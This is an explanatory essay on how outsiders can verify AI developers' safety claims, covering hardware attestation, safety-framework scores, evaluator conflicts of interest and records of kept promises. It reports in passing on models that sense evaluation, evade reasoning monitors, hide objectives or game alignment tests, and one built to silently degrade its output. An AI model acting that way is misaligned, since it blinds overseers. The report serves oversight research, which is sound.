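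Progress since then has been uneven. Red-teaming is now routine at the large developers, some of which also pay people who find jailbreaks. Government institutes and nonprofits test many models before release, though mostly because the developers let them. The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems, and both the United States and Britain have set up public computing programmes for researchers. Some companies have become less open about exactly how much computing power they use. OpenAI withheld the figure from its 2023 report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety.

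Secure hardware has advanced the most. One question behind the 2020 report was whether a user could verify the privacy of a system that translates sensitive documents. *Remote Attestation*, by the Canadian developer Cohere, describes one of the company's commercial products, which lets a customer confirm, before sending any data, that a sealed environment is running the expected code.

Brundage and colleagues cautioned that some important claims can't be verified, and that governments and standards bodies would still have to align developers' incentives with the public interest.

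### How a processor can prove what it ran

The technique behind Cohere's product is called remote attestation. Many modern processors contain a trusted execution environment, a sealed area whose contents even the owner of the computer cannot read or alter. Its hardware also holds a secret signing key. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use this to let an auditor test a model without seeing it, and without showing the developer the test questions. With some details left out, it works like this:

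1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test program and its questions.
2. The sealed environment starts up from published software. The hardware computes a hash of that software, a short string of characters that would come out differently if anybody changed even one character of the original.
3. The environment creates a new encryption key, and the hardware signs a statement containing the key and the hash. The developer and the auditor check the signature and compare the hash with that of the published software.
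4. The developer sends in the encrypted model, and the auditor sends in the encrypted test.
5. The test runs, and the hardware signs a record that ties the hashes of the model, the program and the questions to the score. The record goes into a public log.
6. When members of the public later use the model, another sealed environment checks its hash against the log and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the audited model and its score.

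The developer cannot quietly swap in a different model after the audit, and it never has to show anyone its model. Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud, where the sealed environment had no graphics chip. They report that it cost 2.2 times as much as an ordinary processor and 21.7 times as much as a graphics chip. But the prices in their table put the sealed run at about 48 times the cost of a graphics chip, at $5.80 against $0.12 for 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The 21.7 figure matches the cost of an ordinary processor without the sealed environment, compared with a graphics chip. They expect an overhead as small as five times on newer graphics chips that have their own sealed environments.

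Memory limits also restricted the experiment to a compressed version of a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The compressed model answered 51.4% of the questions correctly on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model. The hardware can certify that one model is a compressed copy of the other, but that doesn't show that the two behave alike. Users also have to trust the hardware's maker, in this case Amazon, and researchers have found ways to attack several such systems.

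*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same technique to safeguards. A guardrail is a program that checks what an AI agent is asked and what it answers, and blocks anything unsafe. An agent's operator might claim to use one but skip it to save money. To prevent this, a published program containing the guardrail runs in the sealed environment and controls the operator's private agent, and the hardware signs a record for each answer. When the researchers altered the guardrail's code, the signed record or the answer itself, the checks caught every attempt. The sealed version took 34% longer on average, and its machine cost 18.5 times as much per hour, though this was only about 19 cents instead of one.

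The signed record proves that the guardrail ran, not that the answer is safe, and Jin and colleagues say that nobody should advertise it as proof of safety. Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails they used, caught only 54% of the unsafe content in their test, so an unsafe answer could pass the check and still come with a valid proof. Because the guardrail's code is public, a dishonest operator can also practise getting round it. The team also ran the AI models on outside services, so the signature covers the request sent to Llama Guard but not how the outside service handled it.

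Attestation is still useful for the narrower purpose of checking whether customers are getting the model they think they are. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, give the example of a hosting company that swaps an expensive model for a cheaper one. Developers can have other reasons to change what a user gets. *Notes on Inference Integrity*, by the research organisation Forethought, describes the system card for Anthropic's model Fable, published in June 2026. The card said that the model's performance would silently get worse if a filter detected somebody using it to develop frontier language models, which the terms of service prohibit. Forethought concluded that companies should take guarantees about what they run as seriously as their descriptions of how a model should behave.

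Anthropic has since publicly committed to developing a prototype of "provable inference", which would sign a model's outputs so that others can trace them to a particular set of weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, quotes the commitment on its page for the *AViD Workshop 2026*. So far this is a promise about what Anthropic will do, and a prototype that outsiders could try would confirm that Anthropic had kept it. A signature covering only the weights would miss some of what worried Forethought, because a company can make a model perform worse by changing its instructions without changing the weights. The signed record would have to cover the surrounding software too.

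A zero-knowledge proof is a purely mathematical alternative that shows somebody did a computation correctly without revealing its secret parts. It would remove the need to trust a chip maker, but Pal and colleagues judge it infeasible for large models.

### How specific the safety frameworks are

Cohere has published one of the AI industry's least checkable safety policies, although its product is among the easiest to check. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025, revised 2026), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave firm commitments more credit than wording like "we may consider".

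| Company | Overall | Analysing risk | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% | 7% |

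These are low marks against a deliberately demanding standard. A company that copied the best existing provision on every point would score only 54%. Most companies say reasonably clearly who decides whether to release a model. They are much less clear about how much risk is too much, and all twelve scored below 25% on that. None promised to let outside evaluators publish without interference.

Two companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were working, and the changes show how a claim stops being checkable. Google DeepMind had set one danger threshold at a substantial acceleration of AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. The new version compares the pace with "historical rates" and gives no number. Google DeepMind also changed a statement that its safety arguments "will be updated" as it learned more to say that they "may be updated if deemed necessary".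 xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places. Neither company explained its changes, and both may have had good reasons, since a precise threshold can turn out to be badly chosen.

Companies also have a legal reason to be vague. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, so a company can reduce its risk of fines by committing to less. The EU's code of practice counteracts this by listing things that a framework must contain.

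The scores are more useful as a guide to what companies have left out of their frameworks than as a ranking. A framework that clearly describes a bad process can score well, and a careful company that writes little down will score badly. Anthropic's score is for a version of its framework that it replaced in February 2026. All the authors did the work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that had helped G42, an Emirati company, write its framework. They disclose this, but G42 came third, ahead of much larger companies.

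### What testing a model's behaviour cannot show

Suppose a company did make a precise claim, that its model has no hidden objectives, meaning goals it pursues without revealing them. Evaluators could question the model and give it tasks for weeks, but a model that concealed an objective throughout would produce the same record as a model that had none. This is the central argument of Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. They accept that tests are often adequate to show that a model has a dangerous ability or to measure its bias. But they think tests cannot establish the absence of deception or hidden objectives, and that laws such as California's increasingly presume evidence of that absence.

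Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that, according to the GPT-6.2 system card, Astra showed more signs than before of knowing when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

How much a clean result means depends on how often the test catches models with hidden objectives. Suppose 5% of models have one. If the test catches a fifth of those, a pass lowers the probability that a model has a hidden objective from 5% to only about 4%. If it catches nine in ten, a pass lowers the probability to about 0.5%. Researchers can estimate the catch rate by planting objectives in models and asking others to find them. Seth and Sankarapu cite one such blind exercise, in which teams with tools for examining a model's internal workings did materially better than a team without access to the model's data. Planted objectives may be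 easier to find than ones that arose by accident.

Seth and Sankarapu also want developers to supply internal evidence, such as results from a probe, a simple detector trained on the activity inside a model. In one study, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Independent evaluators rarely get the access these checks require, so Seth and Sankarapu propose running them in sealed environments like the ones described above. They say this is feasible today for models of up to 70 billion parameters but not yet for the largest ones. They concede that internal evidence could also mislead people, because a company might train a model to pass the probe.

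Defenders of auditing reply that tests can still refute a claim, as SecureBio's did, and that finding a flaw before release is useful even if no one can prove that there are no others. Auditors can also get evidence from logs, internal messages and staff, as well as from the model's behaviour. And a company may not need to show that a model has good intentions if it can show that monitoring and limits on the model's access would keep it from doing much damage with bad ones. Researchers call this approach AI control. Seth and Sankarapu reply that the law often requires evidence of something else. That may be a fault in the law, since people at risk from a model care mainly about whether it will cause harm, and claims about limits and monitoring are easier to check than claims about a model's motives.

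Defenders also point out that aviation regulators accept probabilistic evidence. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers know fairly well how aircraft fail, and that physics limits what an aircraft can do, while nobody can say the same about frontier AI. Their objection seems right for the most serious risks but matters less for narrower questions. Their argument about the law is weaker because it relies on a survey of 21 laws, policies and guidelines, only four of which they checked against the original text.

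### Whether to verify claims or publish the evidence

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who works on outside evaluations with METR, thinks that much of the talk about verification is premature. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, focuses on the danger that people lose control of AI systems. She argues that companies' claims about it are too general for anyone to confirm or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Methods for measuring the danger are also unsettled. For instance, a company can report good results on alignment tests when its training has merely taught the model to do well on those tests.

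She therefore wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Investigators would work more like scientists, who form hypotheses and look for ways to test them, than like auditors ticking off a list of claims. Outside researchers would still have to trust that an evaluator wasn't lying, but they could judge its reasoning for themselves.

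Cotra expects three benefits. Rival companies could learn safety methods from each other, which is legally and socially awkward to do in private. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from speed, could help set standards. And it would be easier to see which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly to the companies. The last point runs against her own interest, since it would expose METR to the same scrutiny.

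Cotra's criticism applies less well to narrower claims. OpenAI could say that a model refuses requests to evade DNA screening, and SecureBio could find that one variant did not refuse them, without a settled science of loss of control. Auditors can also use ordinary records to check many promises about conduct. Auditing could help produce the precision that Cotra finds missing, because an auditor who says publicly that a company's claims are too vague to check may push it to write better ones. She regards verification as a valuable job for outside groups and objects mainly to the order in which people are doing things.

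Publication also can't replace auditors where the evidence has to stay secret, as with tests of whether a model can help make a biological weapon. Where companies can publish the evidence, people who can't assess it would still depend on outside scientists to read it and say publicly if something looked wrong.

METR's August 2026 investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, shows roughly how much an investigation like this can currently make public. Cotra says that a careful reader of the report can interpret the findings about as well as she can. But companies can ask for redactions to protect their intellectual property, and METR did not publish its prompts or code, so outsiders can follow its reasoning but can't repeat the analysis from the published material.

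## Finding out who gains and who pays

Outsiders cannot repeat most tests of frontier models, so they have to take many safety claims on trust. How far to trust a claim depends partly on what the speaker gains if people believe it, and on who is harmed if it is false. A motive to mislead doesn't show that anyone has misled, and Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview was largely right. But such a motive does make a company's reassuring statement less informative, because the company would probably have made it whether or not it was true.

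### What a developer stands to gain

The most obvious interest is sales. A hospital will not buy a model that it expects to leak patients' records, so a company selling to hospitals has a reason to describe its safeguards favourably. Alarming claims can also increase sales, which is why sceptics called the Mythos warning marketing.

Frontier developers also need huge sums for computing, and they raise much of the money from investors who expect the company to grow. Staff often hold shares, so an engineer who argues for delaying a release may lose money if the company agrees. One investor can have several interests. Amazon, for example, has invested in Anthropic, rents it computing power and sells AI models of its own. Those facts alone don't show which outcome Amazon would want in a safety dispute at Anthropic.

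A company preparing to list its shares on a stock exchange has to impress a much larger group of investors by a particular date, so its safety announcements from those months deserve extra scrutiny. But if it lists in the United States, it must also publish a prospectus describing its risks, and investors can sue if the prospectus misleads them. Lawyers tend to include every conceivable risk, so a general warning that AI might cause harm means little. A specific incident or investigation is more informative, particularly if the company doesn't mention it on its website.

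Competition gives every developer a reason to finish testing quickly and call the results good enough. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) quotes a White House official who said that worried companies have "every right, reason and ability to throttle their models". They do, but a company that slows down alone loses customers to rivals that don't.

Developers also care which laws pass. A voluntary safety scheme can persuade a government that it need not legislate, as the tobacco companies hoped their codes would. In September 2026, according to Curi, the White House favoured letting the industry police itself, and OpenAI identified six new incidents and then published a voluntary playbook for reporting them. Henry Papadatos, who runs SaferAI, welcomed the companies' efforts but thought goodwill alone was not enough. A company can also gain by supporting a law if it already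 does what the law would require and its smaller rivals do not.

False claims often harm people who never relied on them, like the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into. Developers bear some of the cost through lawsuits, lost business and fines, but California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for a company worth hundreds of billions. A claim deserves more belief when the speaker would soon lose a great deal if it proved false, as American nuclear operators would have after Three Mile Island.

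### What an assessor stands to gain

Assessors have less money at stake than developers, but their interests can directly affect the verdict. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, note that evaluators may face conflicts of interest when the developers they evaluate pay them or buy their services.

The consulting firm Accenture is an example of an evaluator with mixed interests. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Accenture's staff would test Anthropic's models and safeguards from inside Anthropic. Each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture also earns part of its income by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so it gains when customers feel comfortable with the technology. Accenture's size and reputation may not guarantee its independence, since people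 also said that Arthur Andersen would never risk its reputation for Enron. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system yet for funding independent evaluation.

Other assessors take no fees but still get free use of developers' models. Testing a model means running it, often thousands of times, and companies normally charge by the token. METR uses significant amounts of free tokens from developers for evaluations, research and engineering. Free tokens for evaluations seem harmless, since otherwise only rich assessors could test anything, but free tokens for an assessor's other work are closer to a subsidy.

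Donors are another interest to consider, and Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* gives unusually precise figures on its own. In 2025 this nonprofit assessor received 32% of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. It received nothing from the companies themselves and, as of November 2026, had carried out no paid evaluations. An assessor that gets nearly a third of its income from one company's staff has a reason to worry about offending them, even if the donors want only good research.

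Donors can also push an assessor towards alarm. An organisation whose funders fear an AI catastrophe might expect more money if it finds signs of one. Some of the critics Curi describes object to assessors' ties with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that takes such fears seriously. A reader should ask which way each interest pushes, because an assessor with alarmed donors and friendly contacts at a developer is under pressure in both directions.

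Staff move between developers and assessors, and friendships form, partly because so few people understand frontier models. The companies and safety officials Curi interviewed defend this, saying that the research community has always been small and that former company staff make good evaluators. An assessor's hope of future work is harder to see from outside. The best description of it comes from METR, which in early 2026 examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR explains that it relies on strong working relationships with companies and that this affected its judgment calls. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim because it was "neither solidly defensible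 nor particularly relevant". Careful authors drop weak claims anyway, but METR's account suggests it might have kept a few of them if it hadn't needed the companies' cooperation again.

### Where to look these interests up

Most of this information is free, though it has gaps.

| Interest | Where to look | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A listed company's sales, and its stakes in AI developers | Annual and quarterly reports in EDGAR, the US Securities and Exchange Commission's database | Private developers publish far less |
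| Lobbying on pending laws | The US Senate's lobbying database, the EU Transparency Register | US filings list the bills but not which side the company took |
| Political donations | The US Federal Election Commission's website | Some political nonprofits don't have to name their donors |
| A nonprofit assessor's income | Its funding page, and its US tax return (Form 990) | Returns appear a year or more late, usually without donors' names |
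| Free access to models | The assessor's funding page and the methods section of each report | The cash value |
| Staff shareholdings and career moves | The assessor's conflict-of-interest policy, staff biographies | Friendships, and shares that people kept after changing jobs |

The quickest place to start is usually the assessor's own conflict-of-interest policy, such as Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, evaluators must publish such a policy and follow it. Evaluators helped write that standard, including METR's own staff (METR, 2025). Under Transluce's rules, anyone who works for a developer or has a significant financial interest in it, including through a spouse, must stay out of evaluations of that developer's systems.

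### Why a company's reassurance moves the odds so little

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much an interest matters. In an invented example, a safeguard has a 70% chance of working before anybody comments on it. If it works, the company will say so 95% of the time. If it doesn't, the company will still say it works 60% of the time, perhaps out of dishonesty but just as easily because nobody checked carefully.

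Now imagine 1,000 such safeguards, of which 700 work and 300 do not. The company vouches for 665 of the working ones and 180 of the broken ones. Of the 845 safeguards it vouches for, 665 work, which is about 79%. As a formula:

P(works, given the company says so) = (0.95 × 0.70) / (0.95 × 0.70 + 0.60 × 0.30) ≈ 0.79

So the company's word raises the chance that the safeguard works only from 70% to 79%. Suppose instead that a neutral checker examines the safeguard, and that the checker vouches for 90% of working safeguards and 10% of broken ones. Out of 1,000 safeguards, 700 of which work, the checker would vouch for 630 working ones and 30 broken ones, so its word raises the chance to about 95%.

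The company is more likely than the checker to vouch for a safeguard that works, but its word is weaker evidence because it is also much more likely to vouch for a broken one. A quick way to do the sum is to multiply the odds that the safeguard works by the ratio of the two percentages, which is 95 to 60 (about 1.6) for the company and 90 to 10 (9) for the checker. If both vouch for the safeguard and the checker did its own tests, both ratios apply, and the probability that the safeguard works rises to about 97%. If the checker mostly relied on the company's data, its agreement adds much less.

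Nobody knows the real percentages, but a reader can still ask what the company would have said if the safeguard were broken. If outsiders could easily test the safeguard, or a false statement would bring a heavy penalty, the 60% might fall to 20%, and the company's statement would raise the probability that the safeguard works to about 92%. If the company would say "it works" just as often whether or not it did, the statement is not evidence and the probability stays at 70%. The probability would fall only if the company were more likely to say "it works" when the safeguard was broken. People who treat every corporate denial as a confession are assuming this, usually without evidence.

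A developer can give a favourable first answer without being dishonest. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gives an example. Training that penalises certain reasoning can teach a model to hide its thinking, which would make the reasoning it writes before answering useless for catching bad behaviour. Anthropic at first told METR that it had applied a negligible amount of this training pressure. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the amount may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

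The way a company gathers evidence can also tilt the result. To argue that Claude Opus 4.6 had limited abilities, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. In the final results, none believed that better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) points out that three of the 16 had first called this likely and two had thought it already possible, and that all five changed their answers after follow-up. METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them, though it was unsure how much. It treated the matter as minor and agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was very low. But a company that questions people again after an unwelcome answer will tend to end up with welcome ones, whatever the truth is.

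### Admissions and costly signals

In the same invented example, the company sometimes says that its safeguard has failed. It says this about 120 of the 300 broken safeguards and, through caution or error, about 35 of the 700 working ones. When the company reports a failure, the chance that the safeguard works drops from 70% to about 23%. A failing verdict from the neutral checker would lower it to about 21%, so the company's report is nearly as informative as an independent test, because companies rarely report failures in safeguards that work.

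Statements against the speaker's interest deserve extra weight, such as OpenAI's note that its new models more often failed to mention obstacles. Some admissions only seem to go against the speaker's interest. Volkswagen's confession, for example, told regulators little they could not have found out themselves. A company may also admit small faults to look candid about large ones, so it helps to ask whether the admitted fault would change a buyer's decision.

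Actions can carry the same kind of information. The economist Michael Spence argued in 1973 that employers can learn something from a degree even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as less able people find the degree harder to get. A signal of trustworthiness works in the same way if an untrustworthy actor would find it too hard to imitate. Anthropic's billion dollars for evaluation shows that it takes the subject seriously, but spending alone is not enough, because a rich company with poor safeguards could spend the same sum. Opening records to an outsider who may publish what they show is a better signal, because it would harm a dishonest company much more than an honest one.

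A company can weaken such a signal by keeping the option to withdraw. During METR's exercise in early 2026, any company could leave without the public being told, at any point before it approved the use of its private information. Four companies took part, which is to their credit, but a fifth with bad news could have joined and left without the public knowing. Accepting legal liability for a claim is a stronger signal, since the company pays if the claim is false. O'Neill's sock shop does much the same on a smaller scale by accepting returns.

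### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence that an assessor's pay affects its honesty comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Highly polluting plants there had to hire an outside auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the bill. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator on 473 plants. They picked about half of the plants at random and changed four things for them:

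1. The regulator assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. The auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, so the plant could not reward or punish them.
3. Independent technical staff went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The other plants kept the old arrangement. Their auditors reported that 7% of them broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot that damages lungs, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Many audit firms worked under both arrangements, and they were more truthful under the new one. Plants under the new arrangement then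 cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a modest amount compared with how widely the plants differed), and most of the cut came from the worst polluters.

Under the old system, 41% of plants met the particulate limit and 93% got a clean report. Even if every compliant plant got a clean report, by Bayes' rule that report raised the chance that a plant was compliant from 41% to only 44%, so the audit cost money and produced almost no information.

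The experiment suggests that a bad audit system can corrupt ordinary professionals and that a better one can undo much of the damage. It doesn't show which changes mattered most, because the researchers made them together. Parts of the new system would be hard to copy for AI. Auditors in Gujarat had a legal limit to measure against, which AI assessors mostly lack. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and plenty of auditors, while AI has only a handful of frontier developers and a few competent assessors, so assigning assessors at random would not change much. The repeat checks look easiest to transfer, since a second team could rerun a random sample of an assessor's tests if the developer gave it the same access.

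In 2015 the Gujarat regulator made random assignment part of its regular audit system.

### Evaluator capture and how to pay for assessment

Evaluator capture means that an assessor has come to serve the companies it examines, as many auditors in Gujarat had. Nobody has run a comparable experiment with assessors of AI. Dave and colleagues built a simulation of the market for AI evaluation that could eventually help in studying the problem. It has six developers, one evaluator, a regulator, a media outlet, four types of funder and 51 groups of consumers, who act in turn over 40 monthly rounds. Language models make the organisations' strategic decisions in some runs, and fixed rules make them in others.

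Dave and colleagues ran a simulation that varies whether the evaluator publishes a test's questions and scoring weights or keeps them private. It does not vary who pays the evaluator, so it cannot show how payment leads to capture. Keeping tests private narrowed the gap between a model's score and its users' satisfaction on most tests, but widened it on a few. The gap arose even though the evaluator was honest. Developers learned what raised their scores and invested in that, while users needed something slightly different, and funders rewarded the high scorers. So even an evaluator with no conflict of interest can produce scores that flatter the developers. Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a source of hypotheses to test, and its results depend heavily on values they chose by hand.

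Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. They also want mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and standard contract terms, so that a company can't shop around for a friendly auditor. People moving between auditing and industry would have to wait out a cooling-off period.

Every alternative to company fees brings in a funder with its own interests. An assessor funded by donations doesn't depend on the developer's money, but donors have opinions and can lose interest. Taxes fund AISI, which leaves it exposed to changes of government. Insurers have a good reason to judge risks accurately, because they lose their own money if they underestimate them. But a policy covers losses only up to a limit, so an insurer has little reason to care how far a catastrophe exceeds it. Some insurers would prefer to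 exclude AI from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly whether to allow this.

A compulsory levy comes closest to the Gujarat pool. Listed companies in the United States must already pay a fee that funds the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, so no company can cut off the board's money because it disliked an inspection. Frontier developers could pay a similar fee, perhaps in proportion to their spending on computing, and an independent body could hire the assessors. The levy would shift the risk of capture to whoever ran that body, where the public could watch for it more easily. Unlike donations and voluntary partnerships, a levy needs a law.

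### The dispute over METR's independence

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access like an employee's, and compared the arrangement to having supervisors work inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is not meaningfully independent, it has too few staff, and Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

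Much of the evidence about METR's ties to AI companies comes from METR. Gyges quotes its disclosure that some staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. Curi reports that an Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR. METR has also admitted that its working relationships affected its judgment calls, which is more serious than these ties because it concerns the content of a report.

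METR's finances support the charge much less. Its money comes from foundations, individuals and pooled funds, along with AISI and a small contract with the European AI Office. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it cannot take donations from frontier companies' employees, a stricter rule than Transluce's. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, so it could survive losing any one company's goodwill. The free tokens are its main material benefit from developers.

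Anthropic's own standard, published in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is that an evaluator should not hold equity in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. METR appears to meet the financial part, though it is also worth checking its conflict-of-interest policy for what its staff may own. The operational part is harder to meet. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplies the METR team with equipment and workspace. Any evaluator who works inside a company depends on it in this way, as bank supervisors do, but Gyges is right that a bank cannot send its supervisors home.

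Gyges also argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to the legal standard of independence for accountants. This seems plausible for some individuals. But American law lets accountants take fees from the companies they audit, which METR does not do. METR is therefore more independent than an accounting firm financially, though probably less so in its personal ties. Gujarat and Enron are both examples of how money can compromise auditors.

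METR's conduct is also evidence that Anthropic has not captured it. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote for METR that Anthropic's report was "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" (models pursuing goals that their developer did not intend). They published this although Anthropic had the right to veto the review. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A captured assessor would have little reason to draw attention to either problem.

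A sceptic can reply that METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's reasoning in its reviews but agreed each time that the risk was low. One would expect this whether the risk really was low or METR was willing to dispute everything except the conclusion. A review of the same evidence by an assessor without METR's ties would help to tell these explanations apart, as would a case in which METR rejected a developer's main conclusion.

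On the present evidence, Gyges goes too far in calling METR "not meaningfully independent", but METR's ties are a reason to trust it somewhat less. Suppose the checker in the invented example would vouch for a broken safeguard 25% of the time instead of 10%. Its word would then raise the chance that the safeguard works from 70% to about 89%, compared with 95% for a neutral checker and 79% for the company. That caution should apply more to what METR leaves out than to what it reports, since its own account of the pressure concerns redactions it did not contest and claims it did not make.

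## Checking the record of promises and incidents

In the invented example about safeguards, the most important number was how often a company vouches for a safeguard that doesn't work. Nobody can look that number up, but a company's past behaviour gives some idea of it. Anyone can list what a company has promised, what it then did, and what happened when something went wrong.

### How to score promises

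Each row needs the promise in the company's own words, the date, any condition or deadline, and a saved copy of the page, because companies edit their websites. The row then gets one of four marks:

- kept, if there is evidence that the company did what it said, preferably from somebody else
- broken, if the deadline passed or the condition arose and the company didn't act
- changed, if the company replaced the promise before it fell due
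- unknown, if outsiders can't tell

A changed promise needs to be compared with the original. If the new version requires as much as the old one, nobody has lost anything. If it requires less, and the company made the change just as the old version was about to become a burden, people who relied on the promise are as badly off as if the company had broken it, so it makes sense to count the change as a failure.

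The last column is for how much the developer has to give up to keep the promise. Developers give up little by publishing a system card, and most would do it anyway to attract customers. In July 2023 OpenAI made a much more demanding promise, to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling AI systems smarter than people. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team doing this work, that the team had never received that much. OpenAI had broken up the team a few days earlier.

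Suppose that a company has kept eight of its ten promises. A rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace turns such a count into a forecast. It starts from even odds by adding one imaginary kept promise and one imaginary broken one:

P(the company keeps its next promise) = (kept + 1) / (total + 2) = (8 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 75%

Now suppose that only two of the ten promises were costly to keep, and that the company kept one of them. The estimate for costly promises is (1 + 1) / (2 + 2), or 50%, while the estimate for the other eight is 80%. Someone judging whether the company would delay a lucrative product needs the 50% estimate. It is weak, because with only two cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 85%, and the company's record on the other eight promises can't make it stronger.

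Promises that nobody can check also affect the result. If the same company had also made four such promises, leaving them out would keep the overall estimate at 75%. Counting them all as broken would lower it to 56%, and counting them all as kept would raise it to 81%. Giving the range is more honest than picking one of these figures without explanation.

### The 2023 White House commitments

The best-known study of AI companies' promises, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), used the harshest of those options. It covered the 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, that signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust in 2023 and 2024. The researchers turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the companies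 had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 52%. OpenAI came top with 83%, and Apple, which had signed last, came bottom with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, with an average of 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (A longer version of the paper also gives 22.9% for this average, which can't be right. Eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five scored above two-thirds, so the average could not exceed 21%.)

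These scores measure public disclosure. Wang and colleagues gave a zero when they found no company document showing that the company had taken the action being scored, yet only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A company that had excellent security but kept the details private, which there are good reasons to do, scored the same as a company with no security. Under the four marks above, most of the zeros would be marked "unknown".

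Other features of the method raised the scores. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they didn't make any. Meta got credit for protecting children through its work with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The study also could not show whether the commitments changed what the companies did.

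The study by Wang and colleagues is now a historical record, because the companies and their models have changed a great deal since 2024, but the design fault it identified is still relevant. The White House created no way to monitor whether companies kept their commitments, and it worded some so loosely that the researchers had trouble deciding what would satisfy them. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies making such commitments should publish what they did about each one, perhaps six months later.

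### Pledges to pause

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. Some now made their response depend on what competitors did. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

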